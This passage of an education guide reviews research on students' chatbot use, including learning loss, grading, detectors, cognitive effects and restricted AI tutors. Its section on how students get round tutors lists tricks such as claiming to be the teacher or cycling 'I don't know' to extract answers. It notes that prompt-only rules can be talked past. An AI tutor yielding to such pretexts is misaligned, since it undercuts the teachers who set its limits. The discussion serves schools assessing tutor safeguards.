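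The ChatGPT group studied for 3.2 hours on average and the comparison group for 5.8. Adjusting for study time reduced the gap from 11 percentage points to 6.5. The trial has serious weaknesses. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, and nobody checked whether the comparison group had avoided AI. Each student had prepared one topic, but the test covered them all, so much of it was on material they had at most heard others present.

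Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied adults learning at work. They had a few dozen programmers learn an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant, and then tested everyone without it. The assistant did not make programmers significantly faster, and those who used it averaged 50% on the test, compared with 67% for the others. The test came immediately afterwards, so the trial does not show whether the gap lasted. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain ideas generally did better than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain the result.

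### What to allow

None of these studies tested a school policy, so any rule a school bases on them is a judgement. They do suggest that students can reasonably ask a chatbot to explain an idea, give another example, set practice questions, or find the mistake in an answer they have already attempted. They also suggest that students should not ask it for the answer, paragraph or solution that the assignment is meant to make them produce.

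Teachers can put this to students as "try first, then ask" and write specific instructions on each assignment. For a set of ten equations, a teacher might tell students to attempt all ten, ask the chatbot about any they got wrong, and then do two more without it. But an unrestricted chatbot will usually give the full solution along with the explanation, and a tired student may copy it. Restricted tutors are designed to prevent this.

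The table suggests rules for common kinds of work.

| Work | Chatbot use | What to grade |
|---|---|---|
| Practice exercises | After an attempt, for explanations and checking | A short unaided quiz on the same material |
| Reading before a lesson | To explain hard passages, not to replace the text | Questions at the start of the lesson |
| Long essay or project | Uses that the teacher lists and the student declares | A plan or section written in class, and questions about the finished work |
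| Exam or placement test | None | The supervised result |

Younger secondary students need tighter rules than older ones, because in China they lost more. Strong students should not be exempt, and the rules should cover history and geography as well as mathematics and English.

Teachers should also tell students about the evidence, as Strömberg and colleagues suggest, because a student whose exam scores slip over six months may not connect the decline with the chatbot. Students also tend to mistake the effort of real practice for a sign that they are learning badly. Telling them takes little effort, but it is unlikely to be enough when using the chatbot would free up their evening.

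### What to move into supervised time

Schools should bring some practice into class, not only supervise more exams. Exams show that students have not learned, but students miss the learning earlier, when they skip practice. Teachers can make time for practice in class by having students read or watch some explanations at home, where a chatbot can do little harm and may help. Students can then work on problems in class, where the teacher can see them get stuck.

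Teachers can start with short recall quizzes, which take little time. In a class with four 50-minute lessons a week, a weekly ten-minute quiz takes 5% of lesson time, and students can mark it themselves. The teacher learns what the class knows without help, and recalling the material strengthens students' memory of it, as Roediger and Karpicke's experiments showed. Students who know the quiz is coming also have a reason to do the homework themselves.

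Rismanchian and colleagues warn that supervising all student work would be impractical, and that the expense would fall hardest on institutions with the least money. A timed essay in a classroom also does not test whether a student can spend three weeks researching and revising, and some disabled students need software they can't use in a locked-down exam room. Schools should therefore keep some long unsupervised work and ask each student a few questions about it afterwards. Five minutes each for 30 students takes two and a half hours, so a teacher might manage this twice a year but not every week.

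Rismanchian and colleagues prefer to set more tasks that AI cannot easily do, such as their graph problems, but they acknowledge that these will not stay hard for AI because newer systems can read images and operate a browser. Homework may stop being safe from AI after a single term, and a teacher who keeps redesigning it will have less time for other work.

Someone in the school, such as a form tutor, also has to look at results across subjects. Among students who do not use AI, a fall of about 20% in one subject occurs in roughly 4% of monthly records, so a history teacher who sees one has little reason for alarm. A fall of that size in seven subjects at once is good reason for alarm, especially if homework marks have gone up.

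### Grading homework that AI can do

Teachers could once get some idea of what students knew from their homework marks. Among the Chinese AI users with above-average homework marks, those with higher homework marks tended to have lower exam marks. A child whose parents see a run of good homework marks may therefore have stopped learning.

Grading such homework also rewards outsourcing. Suppose outsourcing raises a student's homework marks by 18% and lowers their exam marks by 20%, as in the Chinese data. If homework makes up 30% of the final grade and exams make up the rest, outsourcing lowers the grade by 8.6% (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 18). If homework makes up 60%, outsourcing raises the grade by 2.8%. The two effects cancel out when homework makes up about 53%. Even below that level, outsourcing saves students nearly 20 minutes on each assignment, while the exam loss takes months to appear. Honest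 students see classmates doing less work for better marks, and Riley describes students who feel that they must use AI to keep up.

Strömberg and colleagues suggest giving more weight to in-person, closed-book assessments, and having parents and teachers monitor time and effort instead of homework scores. Time is hard to monitor because a student can open an assignment, leave it open for an hour and then paste in the answers. The researchers also point out that requiring more time may not help students who do not know how to learn with AI.

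If homework counts for nothing, some students will stop doing it. A workable compromise is to check that students have attempted it, comment where that helps, and base the grade on a short quiz drawn from the same questions. Students who did the work then have an advantage, and those who used a chatbot well keep what they learned from it. The drawback is that anxious students face more tests, so each quiz should count for little.

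### Bans

A school can ban chatbots in classrooms, and for most lessons with younger students it probably should. A ban on home use is harder to enforce. ChatGPT is not officially available in mainland China, but some students in the county reached it through virtual private networks, and about 80% of students used some form of AI. A home ban would most hurt the students who obey it, including those who have nobody else to explain the homework. It would also give the others a reason to hide their use from teachers, who need to know about it.

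Supporters of a ban can reply that it would be worth having even if many students sometimes broke it, as long as it turned heavy users into light ones. Students who used AI for up to an hour a week lost 5% in monthly exams, while those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%. Heavy users differ from light ones in other ways, so the gain from reducing their use would probably be smaller than that gap. The companies that run chatbots could enforce a ban far better than schools can. According to Riley, Chinese AI companies switch off their products during high-stakes exam periods.

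Rismanchian told Jill Barshay of The Hechinger Report that students need to value their own learning, and he does not think simply banning AI is the answer. As an international student, he used ChatGPT to polish his English, but he stopped using it for writing when he noticed that he was losing the ability to write. He still uses it for code.

### AI detectors

Detectors, which are programs that estimate whether a person or an AI wrote a text, can unfairly make more mistakes with some students' writing than with others'. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native English speakers had written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors labelled more than half of these essays as AI-written, but they rarely mislabelled essays by American eighth graders. The best detectors have improved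 a lot since then.

A school that runs every essay through an AI detector will accuse some innocent students, even if the detector is accurate. Suppose it catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 80 of them and 9 honest ones, so about one accusation in ten is false. If only 20 are AI-written, it flags 16 of them and about 10 honest ones, so more than a third of the accusations are false. In 2023 Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's AI detector, partly because a 1% error rate would have meant about 750 wrong flags among the 75,000 papers the university had submitted the year before.

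Detectors also can't identify AI use in a page of algebra or a multiple-choice worksheet, and students can rewrite a chatbot's essay in their own words without learning much from it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that schools should stop policing AI in homework.

Other evidence of misconduct is weak too. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that homework and exams differ in format, stakes and timing as well as in access to AI, so a large gap between the marks is not proof. Asking the student may not settle the matter either. In an earlier study of 70 undergraduates, Rismanchian and colleagues found that more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it.

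A teacher who doubts that a student wrote an essay can ask the student to explain one of its arguments or to write a paragraph on a related question in class. The teacher can then tell whether the student has learned what the essay was meant to teach or still needs to be taught it, regardless of who wrote the essay.

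## Judging whether the harm reaches thinking skills and development

The exam losses in China and the poor test results of students who prepared with ChatGPT mostly concern school subjects. A student who has AI do a term's homework on photosynthesis knows less about it, but a teacher can teach it again. Many parents fear the worse outcome that AI will leave students unable to think. A lasting loss of ability would justify much tighter restrictions than a gap in biology, so schools need to know how well founded this fear is.

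Discussions of the danger often run together three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| **Topic loss:** the student learned less about photosynthesis | An unaided test on photosynthesis some weeks later, compared with similar students who did without AI |
| **Weaker habits of thought:** the student gives up sooner and questions less, whatever the subject | Unaided, unfamiliar tasks, set before the student started using AI and again months later |
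| **Harm to development:** the child fails to acquire abilities that others have by the same age | Tests of the same children over several years, compared with similar children who used less AI |

A student who misses three weeks of school with a broken leg will know less about photosynthesis, but this does not show that their reasoning has been harmed. Knowledge and reasoning are still connected, because students need knowledge to reason with. A student who learns less in eight subjects for six years will have less knowledge to draw on and less practice in thinking.

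The harm has several names, which can make it sound better established than it is. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, mentions "cognitive debt" and "AI-Chatbot-Induced Cognitive Atrophy". Atrophy is the loss of an ability someone already had, so the word describes the risk to adults better than the risk to children.

### Giving up after ten minutes of help

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with 1,222 paid participants in the United States, recruited through an online research platform. In the first trial, everyone received 15 fraction problems, and about half had an AI assistant for the first 12. The researchers had already given the assistant each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The assistant was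 then removed without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

Participants could skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on their answers and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying. The table shows the results on the final three problems of each trial.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: comparison group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: comparison group |
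|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the gap between the groups. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could meet that threshold by copying. This rule and an attention check removed 41 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the comparison group lost many more of its weakest members. Liu and colleagues recognised this and ran the second trial with an unaided pretest. The gap in problems solved shrank from 0.42 standard deviations (SD) to 0.19 SD, or about one problem fewer for every five or six people in the AI group. The difference in skipping could easily have been chance.

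In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final fraction problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, which makes it more plausible that asking for answers lowered their scores. But the 12% who didn't use the assistant solved 89%, far more than the comparison group. Having the assistant can hardly have helped them, since they didn't use it. They were probably more able or more determined from the start, in ways that three easy pretest problems missed, and the people who asked for answers may have been less so.

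The trials show that AI help can lower accuracy, and probably effort, within 15 minutes. Accuracy fell partly because the comparison group had just practised 11 or 12 fraction problems and many of the AI users had not. Skipping problems is closer to a habit of thought, but participants who had just lost the tool without warning may have skipped out of annoyance, which may be brief. Nobody tested them the next day or on a different kind of task, so the trials can't show whether the skipping would last or extend to other work, such as reading a difficult poem.

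Liu and colleagues worry that daily AI use over months or years could have profound effects, and they suggest two ways these could build up. People who see AI finish tasks in seconds may come to expect tasks to be quick, so that unaided work feels harder and they turn to AI again. They may also miss the chance to find out how much they can manage alone. Both ideas are plausible, but some short-term effects wear off each time instead of accumulating, and only a longer trial could show whether that happens here.

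*When ChatGPT Is Gone* (2024) followed people for longer, though it studied creativity instead of persistence. In the study, 61 college students did creative tasks over seven days, some of them with ChatGPT. When the students worked without it on the seventh and thirtieth days, the creative performance of those who had used it was back at its starting level, but their ideas were still more alike than those of the students who had never used it.

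### Brain activity and "metacognitive laziness"

The best-known study of AI and thinking is Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues' *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). Over four months, 54 people from universities around Boston, aged 18 to 39, each wrote three short essays in 20-minute sessions. One group used ChatGPT, another used Google without its AI answers, and a third used no tools. The researchers recorded voltage changes on participants' scalps with electroencephalography (EEG) and used the recordings to estimate connectivity, meaning how strongly activity in different parts of the brain was linked.

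Connectivity was weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group with no tools. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. In a fourth session, 18 people swapped conditions. Those who switched from ChatGPT to writing without tools showed more connectivity than before, but less than people who had written without tools from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues call the possible long-term harm "cognitive debt".

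The difficulty with quoting is the clearest result, and it is unsurprising, since people remember little of a text they did not write. The brain recordings are much harder to interpret, because strong connectivity can accompany deep engagement but can also signal inefficiency or overload. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* attributes this caution to Kosmyna, who also says that the study did not find "dumbness in the brain" and cannot show the effects of habitual use.

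Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a published comment on the study, calculated that it needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. By the same calculation, the more usual 80% chance would require about 100, still nearly twice as many people as took part. They add that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without explaining clearly how they allowed for false positives. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise would produce about 50 "significant" results.

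Only the fourth session bears on lasting harm, and it is the weakest part of the study. It had only 18 participants, and they wrote about topics they had already covered, so familiarity may explain some of the differences. Stanković and colleagues also found that the paper's results and discussion sections contradict each other on which of the swapped groups quoted its essays more accurately. The study is reasonable evidence that people engage less with an essay while ChatGPT writes it, but very weak evidence that their thinking was worse afterwards.

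Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, ran a better-controlled experiment on writing. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as noticing that an argument doesn't work and deciding to reread the source. They had 117 university students, all writing in English as a second language, spend two hours reading about education and writing an essay on its future. The students, who had been randomly assigned to four groups, then had an hour to revise with a chatbot, a human writing expert, a set of automated feedback tools or no extra help. The chatbot used GPT-4 and gave advice but would not write the essay.

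The chatbot group improved their essays more than any other group, but they did no better or worse than the others on ten-question tests of what they had learned and whether they could apply it to AI in healthcare.

The "laziness" in Fan and colleagues' title rests on records of students' clicks, keystrokes and page views. Students with the chatbot kept moving between it and their essay, while students without help more often went back to the reading and the instructions. That pattern suggests they let the chatbot judge their work. But the chatbot group did not monitor or plan significantly less than students with no help, and they opened the instructions and marking criteria more often. Students with a human expert also read less, and consulting a writing teacher isn't usually considered lazy. Fan and colleagues say only that AI "may" promote dependence. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative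 AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) later summarises the result as reduced engagement in processes such as orientation (checking what the task requires), although the chatbot group did more of this than the students working alone. The revision also lasted only an hour, which is too short to establish a habit.

### Surveys and the problem of which came first

Researchers can use surveys to study habits that experiments are too short to capture. Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed and interviewed 666 people of different ages and levels of education. Those who used AI tools more often had lower critical-thinking scores, and Gerlich attributed the link to cognitive offloading, based on a statistical analysis. The journal published a correction to the paper in September 2025.

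Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. The students rated their use of and trust in generative AI, and their agreement with statements about their own reflection, critical thinking and need to understand what they study. A student whose use was one standard deviation (SD) above average was typically 0.66 SD below average on reflection, 0.41 SD below on critical thinking and 0.21 SD below on the need to understand. Students who enjoyed technology, took risks with it and felt confident using it were the most prone to this pattern, and previous experience with AI did not protect against it.

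These figures are large, but they come from students' descriptions of themselves, not from a test such as finding the flaw in an argument. Like PISA, the survey questioned each student only once, so it can't show whether AI use came before the weaker habits.

Such a survey could mislead even if AI never changed anyone. Suppose that 50 of 100 students enjoy puzzling over problems and 50 don't. Only 10 of those who enjoy it use AI every day, because the others would rather work things out themselves, while 40 of those who dislike it use AI every day. The survey would find that 20% of daily users enjoy puzzling, compared with 80% of the other students, which could be mistaken for evidence that AI had made daily users less curious.

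Something else could also cause both, such as an evening job that leaves less time for coursework. With statistical models like the one Choudhuri and colleagues used, researchers decide which way a relationship runs before estimating its strength, so a good fit doesn't prove the direction. The paper's title refers to AI's "impacts", but its limitations section says it reports associations, not causes.

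Causation may run both ways, with students who are reluctant to think turning to AI and becoming more reluctant as they use it. To separate the two effects, researchers would need measurements from before and after students started using AI, like the monthly exam marks in the Chinese study. Preferably, they would test students on tasks rather than ask them to rate themselves.

### A trial of ChatGPT and training in reasoning

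*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether students stop using a thinking skill when ChatGPT is available. The participants were 1,053 first-year undergraduates in economics, finance and management. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to receive training in causal reasoning, access to ChatGPT, both or neither. Bocconi University, in Milan, describes the trial as a collaboration with OpenAI, and four of the twelve authors had worked for the company as employees or contractors.

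The training was a short game that taught students to explain why an action would work and when it would fail. Students then had 45 minutes to write a recommendation of up to 180 words on how the university could get more alumni to know about and use its merchandise shop. For example, a student might suggest emailing a discount before a reunion, and a trained student might add that people planning a visit are already thinking about the university, and that the idea will fail if few of them open the email.

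ChatGPT raised the average mark from about 2.1 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Training did not raise marks, but it changed students' reasoning. Trained students explained how their ideas would work about 0.55 SD more often than students with neither training nor ChatGPT, and stated conditions for failure about 0.85 SD more often. Their ideas were also more varied. These gains also appeared when trained students had ChatGPT, and ChatGPT alone did not make ideas less varied.

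The result counts against the view that a capable chatbot immediately makes students abandon what they know. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) presents ChatGPT and the training as complementary, and the data on reasoning support this. But the researchers judged the reasoning from texts that ChatGPT may have helped to write. A trained student could have asked it to add a reason and a condition for failure. That would show that the student remembered the lesson, but not that they could have done the reasoning alone.

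Students in Asirvatham and colleagues' trial had ChatGPT throughout the task and took no unaided test afterwards. The researchers say they cannot tell whether students acquired knowledge or only produced better output. The trial therefore doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, who found the drop only after taking the AI away. It also lasted one class period, in which students used a skill they had learned minutes earlier, so it can't show what three years of using ChatGPT would do to that skill.

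The markers in the trial followed a detailed scheme and gave lower marks, on average, to answers that explained mechanisms or stated conditions for failure. They also marked down unusual ideas. If a school wants students to keep reasoning when a chatbot can supply the standard answer, its marking schemes have to reward the reasoning.

### Younger children

Most of these studies tested adults. The undergraduates could already read well, plan an essay and pay attention through a dull lecture when they started using chatbots, while an eight-year-old is still learning to do all three. A child who never learns to write an essay has no skill to recover, unlike an adult who may get rusty after giving up essays but can practise again.

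In the Brookings Institution's *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026), Rebecca Winthrop, who led the institution's task force on AI and education, considers "cognitive decline" the wrong term because it usually refers to ageing. She prefers "cognitive stunting", by analogy with children who grow too little for lack of food. The analogy makes clear that the harm is to development rather than a loss of existing ability, but it also suggests a condition that doctors can diagnose, which they can't yet do. Winthrop asks whether any existing test could serve as the equivalent of a height chart.

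In January 2026, the Washington think tank Brookings published its main report, *A new direction for students in an AI world*, which it called a "premortem", an attempt to foresee failures in time to prevent them. The team interviewed hundreds of educators, parents and students, examined more than 400 research articles and consulted a panel of experts (Brookings, *AI's future for students is in our hands*). The report concluded that the risks of AI to young people currently outweigh its benefits, and damage to children's cognitive growth heads its list of risks (GBH, *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says*, 2026).

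The report describes a loop in which students offload work, get good grades, depend more on AI and decline further. It attributes this account to the study's participants, and Winthrop says the team chose the word "decline" because participants used it. Teachers' observations are a good reason to investigate, but a teacher can't easily tell whether a class has become less able or just less willing to do homework. In *NEPC Review*, written for the National Education Policy Center, Penuel (2026) praises the report's breadth but says it "does not systematically weigh evidence". In her later article, Winthrop supports the concern about thinking with a survey and a study of brain activity during essay writing, but neither kind of study can show that a child's development has suffered.

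There is better evidence that school-age students learn less about the topic they are studying when they use AI. Choudhuri and colleagues describe a secondary school experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues, in which students who relied on AI-written notes found the work easier but remembered less than those who wrote their own. The Chinese study, in which younger students lost more, lasted long enough to detect slow changes, but it used school marks, which can fall because students skipped their homework even if their attention and reasoning are unharmed.

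AI does not always harm younger learners. Hossain and Nawmi cite a study in which young learners became better at writing and at managing their own work when teachers built AI into lessons on writing strategies. The 12- to 14-year-olds in Sierra Leone gained from using Google's tutor in class. Younger children spend more of their working day with a teacher than undergraduates do, so they have less time to copy answers. Results from undergraduates could therefore overstate the harm to closely supervised children as easily as they could understate it for unsupervised ones.

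Researchers could measure development with existing tools. Winthrop points to the NIH Toolbox, a set of tests from the American National Institutes of Health with norms for each age from seven upwards, and to the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, which follows more than 10,000 young people. Adding good questions about AI use to such a study would let researchers compare children who had similar scores before they started using AI. OpenAI is developing its own measures of persistence, motivation and creative problem-solving over time, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026). Those could be useful, but the company has a stake in the results, so outside researchers should have access to the data.

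A school can also run its own, rougher check. Twice a year, a teacher could give each class an unfamiliar problem, allow 15 minutes without any device, and record how many students leave it blank or stop early. A change from one year to the next would not reveal the cause, since classes differ and AI is only one influence on them. But the records would be firmer evidence than staff impressions of whether students are giving up sooner.

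### Calculators and search engines

Defenders of AI often reply that people said the same about calculators. The comparison is worth taking seriously because teachers' fears about calculators were reasonable and researchers tested them. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies in 1986 and found that average students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally got better at paper-and-pencil mathematics too. Aimee Ellington's 2003 analysis of 54 studies also found that calculators did not hinder the development of mathematical skills. Using a calculator for long division can give students more time to work out which calculations a problem requires.

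Search engines are a closer match to generative AI, since they cover every subject. Psychologists have found that people are less likely to remember information they expect to find online, an effect Choudhuri and colleagues call the "Google effect". This is a real loss, but few people would give up search engines to avoid it. In Kosmyna and colleagues' experiment, the group that used Google quoted its essays as accurately as the group with no tools. Stanković and colleagues point out that this result undermines the idea that thinking suffers more as a tool gives more help. On this view, schools adapt to each new tool, and the skills that fade are mostly those that people no longer need.

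Hembree and Dessart found one exception, in fourth grade, when children are nine or ten and still learning arithmetic. Sustained calculator use in that grade seemed to hinder basic skills in average students. This fits Winthrop's distinction between offloading a skill and never building it, and it suggests that the reassuring results depended on teachers having taught the skill first.

A calculator also leaves the student with most of the thinking. In a problem about two trains that leave different stations at different times, the student still has to read the question, work out what is being asked, choose the operations and notice if the answer is absurd. A student with a chatbot can skip these steps by photographing the page. A student using a search engine still has to choose between sources and combine them, while a chatbot can write the finished paragraph. Liu and colleagues add that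 skills such as fractions and reading may look safe to delegate but are prerequisites for algebra and critical reasoning.

Calculators were also easier for schools to control than chatbots. Teachers could introduce them after students had learned their multiplication tables and set some exam papers without them, and calculators didn't help with subjects such as history. The studies of calculators therefore support giving students a chatbot for work they have already learned to do, with regular practice and tests without it. They don't show that a chatbot is harmless for a nine-year-old who has it write her stories before she has learned to write them herself.

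## Choosing and setting up an AI tutor

A school that wants a chatbot to explain material without giving students finished answers can use a restricted tutor. Trials suggest that these tutors can avoid the harm that an unrestricted chatbot does. It is less certain whether students learn more with a restricted tutor than without one, and this depends partly on whether they use it.

### How a restricted tutor works

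Most restricted tutors run on the same kind of language model as an ordinary chatbot, with added material and rules. Suppose a class is learning to solve equations such as 3(x − 2) = 12. Before the lesson, a teacher or the supplier gives the software the problem, a full solution (x − 2 = 4, so x = 6) and common mistakes, such as multiplying only the x by 3, which gives 3x − 2 = 12 and x = 14/3. The software also has instructions that the student doesn't see, such as to ask for an attempt first, reveal one step at a time and never state the final answer.

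The student has to enter something before the tutor helps. If she enters 14/3, the tutor can match it to the known mistake and ask what the 3 outside the bracket multiplies. If she is still stuck, it can tell her that 3 times x is 3x and ask for 3 times 2. A third hint might give her 3x − 6 = 12 to finish. The tutor would show the whole solution only after several attempts, and a well-designed one would then set a new equation for her to solve alone.

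The stored solution stops the tutor from leading the student towards a wrong answer and keeps its hints consistent with her teacher's method. The list of mistakes lets the tutor respond to the step she got wrong instead of explaining the whole topic again.

Some AI tutors search the course's textbook and slides for passages relevant to a student's question, and the model answers from those passages. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. Shapiro and Lindemann (2026), in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*, describe such a tutor at a Canadian business school. They warn that a model can find the right passage and still misstate it. For quizzes, their tutor uses 435 questions with hints written in advance, so students can't get the answer by rewording their request for a hint. However, if a student skips a question, the software shows the explanation.

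Buyers should ask which rules the software itself enforces. If a rule exists only as an instruction to the model, a persistent student may get the model to break it. If the software locks the solution button until the student enters an answer, she can't unlock it by pleading with the model.

### How students get round it

Some students will try to get the answer even from a tutor that gives hints. In *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026), a four-week study of such a tutor for programming, students said it helped them, but some tried to make it write full solutions.

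Students can game an AI tutor by typing "I don't know" until the hints run out, entering a random number as an attempt, asking for a "similar example" with the same numbers, or claiming to be the teacher checking the answer key. Older tutoring software had the same problem. In 2004, Ryan Baker and colleagues reported that students who often gamed a Carnegie Mellon mathematics tutor, by guessing systematically or clicking through the hints, learned only about two-thirds as much as similar students who didn't.

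The easiest way round is to open a second chatbot in another browser tab, and no setting inside the tutor can prevent that.

### The Turkish trial

The best-known evidence for restriction comes from a trial at a Turkish high school, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025). Nearly a thousand students took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised problems on it and then sat an exam without help.

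The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their books and notes. Others had an unrestricted chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The rest had a restricted tutor that ran on the same model. This tutor had the solution to each problem, the mistakes teachers expected and the teachers' advice on how to respond to them. It was instructed to give hints instead of the answer.

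Students with the unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher than the comparison group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Students with the restricted tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. Contractor and Reyes convert the exam differences to −0.19 and −0.01 standard deviations (SD) respectively. Their figures imply that, out of 100 marks, the unrestricted group scored about 5 fewer than the comparison group, which averaged only about 31.

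The restricted tutor therefore prevented the harm, but students learned no more with it than with their books and notes. A school that saw only the practice scores would have wrongly concluded that the tutor greatly improved learning.

The restricted tutor differed from the unrestricted chatbot both in withholding answers and in having the correct ones, so the trial can't show which difference prevented the harm. The chatbot solved the problems correctly only about half the time, so some students were copying wrong answers, which may be one reason it raised practice scores much less than the tutor did. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so students who copy from them will pick up fewer errors but also get better marks for copying.

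Students misjudged the effects of both tools. Those who used the unrestricted chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those who used the restricted tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

Nobody knows why the restricted tutor produced no gain. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues suggest in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) that students may have lost interest once they realised the tutor wouldn't give them the answers. The hints may also have replaced thinking that the comparison group had to do for itself. Each exam came straight after practice, so the trial doesn't show how the two tools would compare after a year of use.

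### Trials that found gains

Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, found much better results with 194 physics students at Harvard. For one lesson, half the students used an AI tutor while the others attended class, and for the next lesson they swapped. The classes were good by most standards, with students working on problems together and getting feedback from the lecturer. Even so, on a test immediately after each lesson, students showed roughly twice as much learning with the tutor. They also spent less time with the tutor, a median of 49 minutes compared with 60 in class.

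The instructors had built the tutor for this course. According to the public broadcaster KQED, they instructed it to reveal only one step at a time and to encourage students to try a problem before it showed the answer. They also gave it the full solutions. A school that buys a general tutoring product gets none of that preparation, and it probably has fewer students who will work hard on physics for 49 minutes unsupervised. The trial covered two lessons and didn't test what students remembered weeks later.

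Google's LearnLM team, which adapts the company's AI models for teaching, and the mathematics platform Eedi tested an AI tutor with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). When a student got a question wrong, the platform offered either a written hint or an online chat. Some chats were with a human tutor. In others, LearnLM drafted each message and a human tutor approved, edited or rewrote it before the student saw it. LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer, an explanation of the misconception behind it, and an instruction to guide the student by asking questions.

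The table shows how often students then answered correctly.

| Help after a wrong answer | Same question, second try | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, with a human checking | 93.0% | 66.2% |

On the second try, students who had chatted with a tutor did more than 25 percentage points better than those who had read a hint. On the next topic, which they started without help, the advantage shrank to 4.5 points for human tutoring and 10 for LearnLM. Those gains are still useful, but a school that judged the tutoring by the second try would greatly overestimate how much it helps on new topics.

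Students did 5.5 points better on the next topic after chats with LearnLM than after chats with human tutors. The plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so the trial is stronger evidence that LearnLM is about as good as a human tutor than that it is better. The next topic belonged to the same sequence of lessons, so the question did not test long-term memory.

Tutors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with at most two characters changed, and they found only five factual errors. Most of their edits concerned the student's patience or feelings. In 44.3% of the edited messages, about a tenth of all drafts, they adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had understood or had had enough. Without the tutors' check, students would have received those messages unedited, so the same results can't be assumed for LearnLM working alone.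 The supervised version still saves labour, since 82.4% of the tutors named supporting several students at once as its most useful feature.

The larger LearnLM trial, in Sierra Leone, used Google's AI tutor in mathematics lessons without a human tutor approving each message. The gain of 0.26 SD was measured in 1,423 of the 1,763 students enrolled. The missing students, nearly a fifth of the total, may have differed from those who stayed. The comparison classes continued with their usual lessons, so the trial measured the combined effect of the tutor and the changed lessons. It doesn't show that a British or American school would gain as much.

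### Whether restriction is what helps

One experiment in Contractor and Reyes's review seems to contradict the Turkish result. Fischer and colleagues (2025) had 334 university students in Berlin study two excerpts from an economics textbook, some with an AI tutor that drew on the text. Students who could use the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher on an unaided exam than students with only the textbook. Those who could use it only after ten minutes of reading alone scored 0.13 SD higher, a gain that could be due to chance.

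"Restricted" has a different meaning in this experiment. Both AI groups had the same tutor, but one had to wait ten minutes before using it. The experiment therefore offers no evidence against tutors that hold back answers. It offers weak evidence against making students struggle alone with a new text before they can ask a question. With about 110 students in each group, a gap as large as the 0.21 SD between the two AI groups would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

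The Berlin students also had no worksheet to hand over. They had a text to read and an exam that paid them for right answers, so they had good reason to use the tutor to understand the text. Restricting a tutor probably matters most when students can submit what it produces.

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that compared the same AI tool with and without measures to encourage better use. In four of them, students did better on later tests with the measures, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. The measures included withholding answers, a set sequence of prompts, written advice and a requirement to take notes. In the Turkish trial the advantage was 0.18 SD, but that only brought students up to the level of those who had no AI.

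The other two experiments found no learning benefit. In Nottingham, students given written advice pasted fewer questions into ChatGPT, but their scores didn't rise. In Munich, students learned no more from the purpose-built programming tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. A label such as "Socratic" or "guided" therefore doesn't show that a product helps students learn, so it's worth looking at the product's trials.

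### Students who barely use the tutor

Students have less reason to open an AI tutor that withholds answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report the longest trial of such a tutor, which ran for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. They randomly assigned some grades to use Khan Academy, a free practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo during daily remedial mathematics sessions. Khanmigo asks guiding questions and doesn't supply answers. The other grades continued with their usual remedial teaching, which included other practice software.

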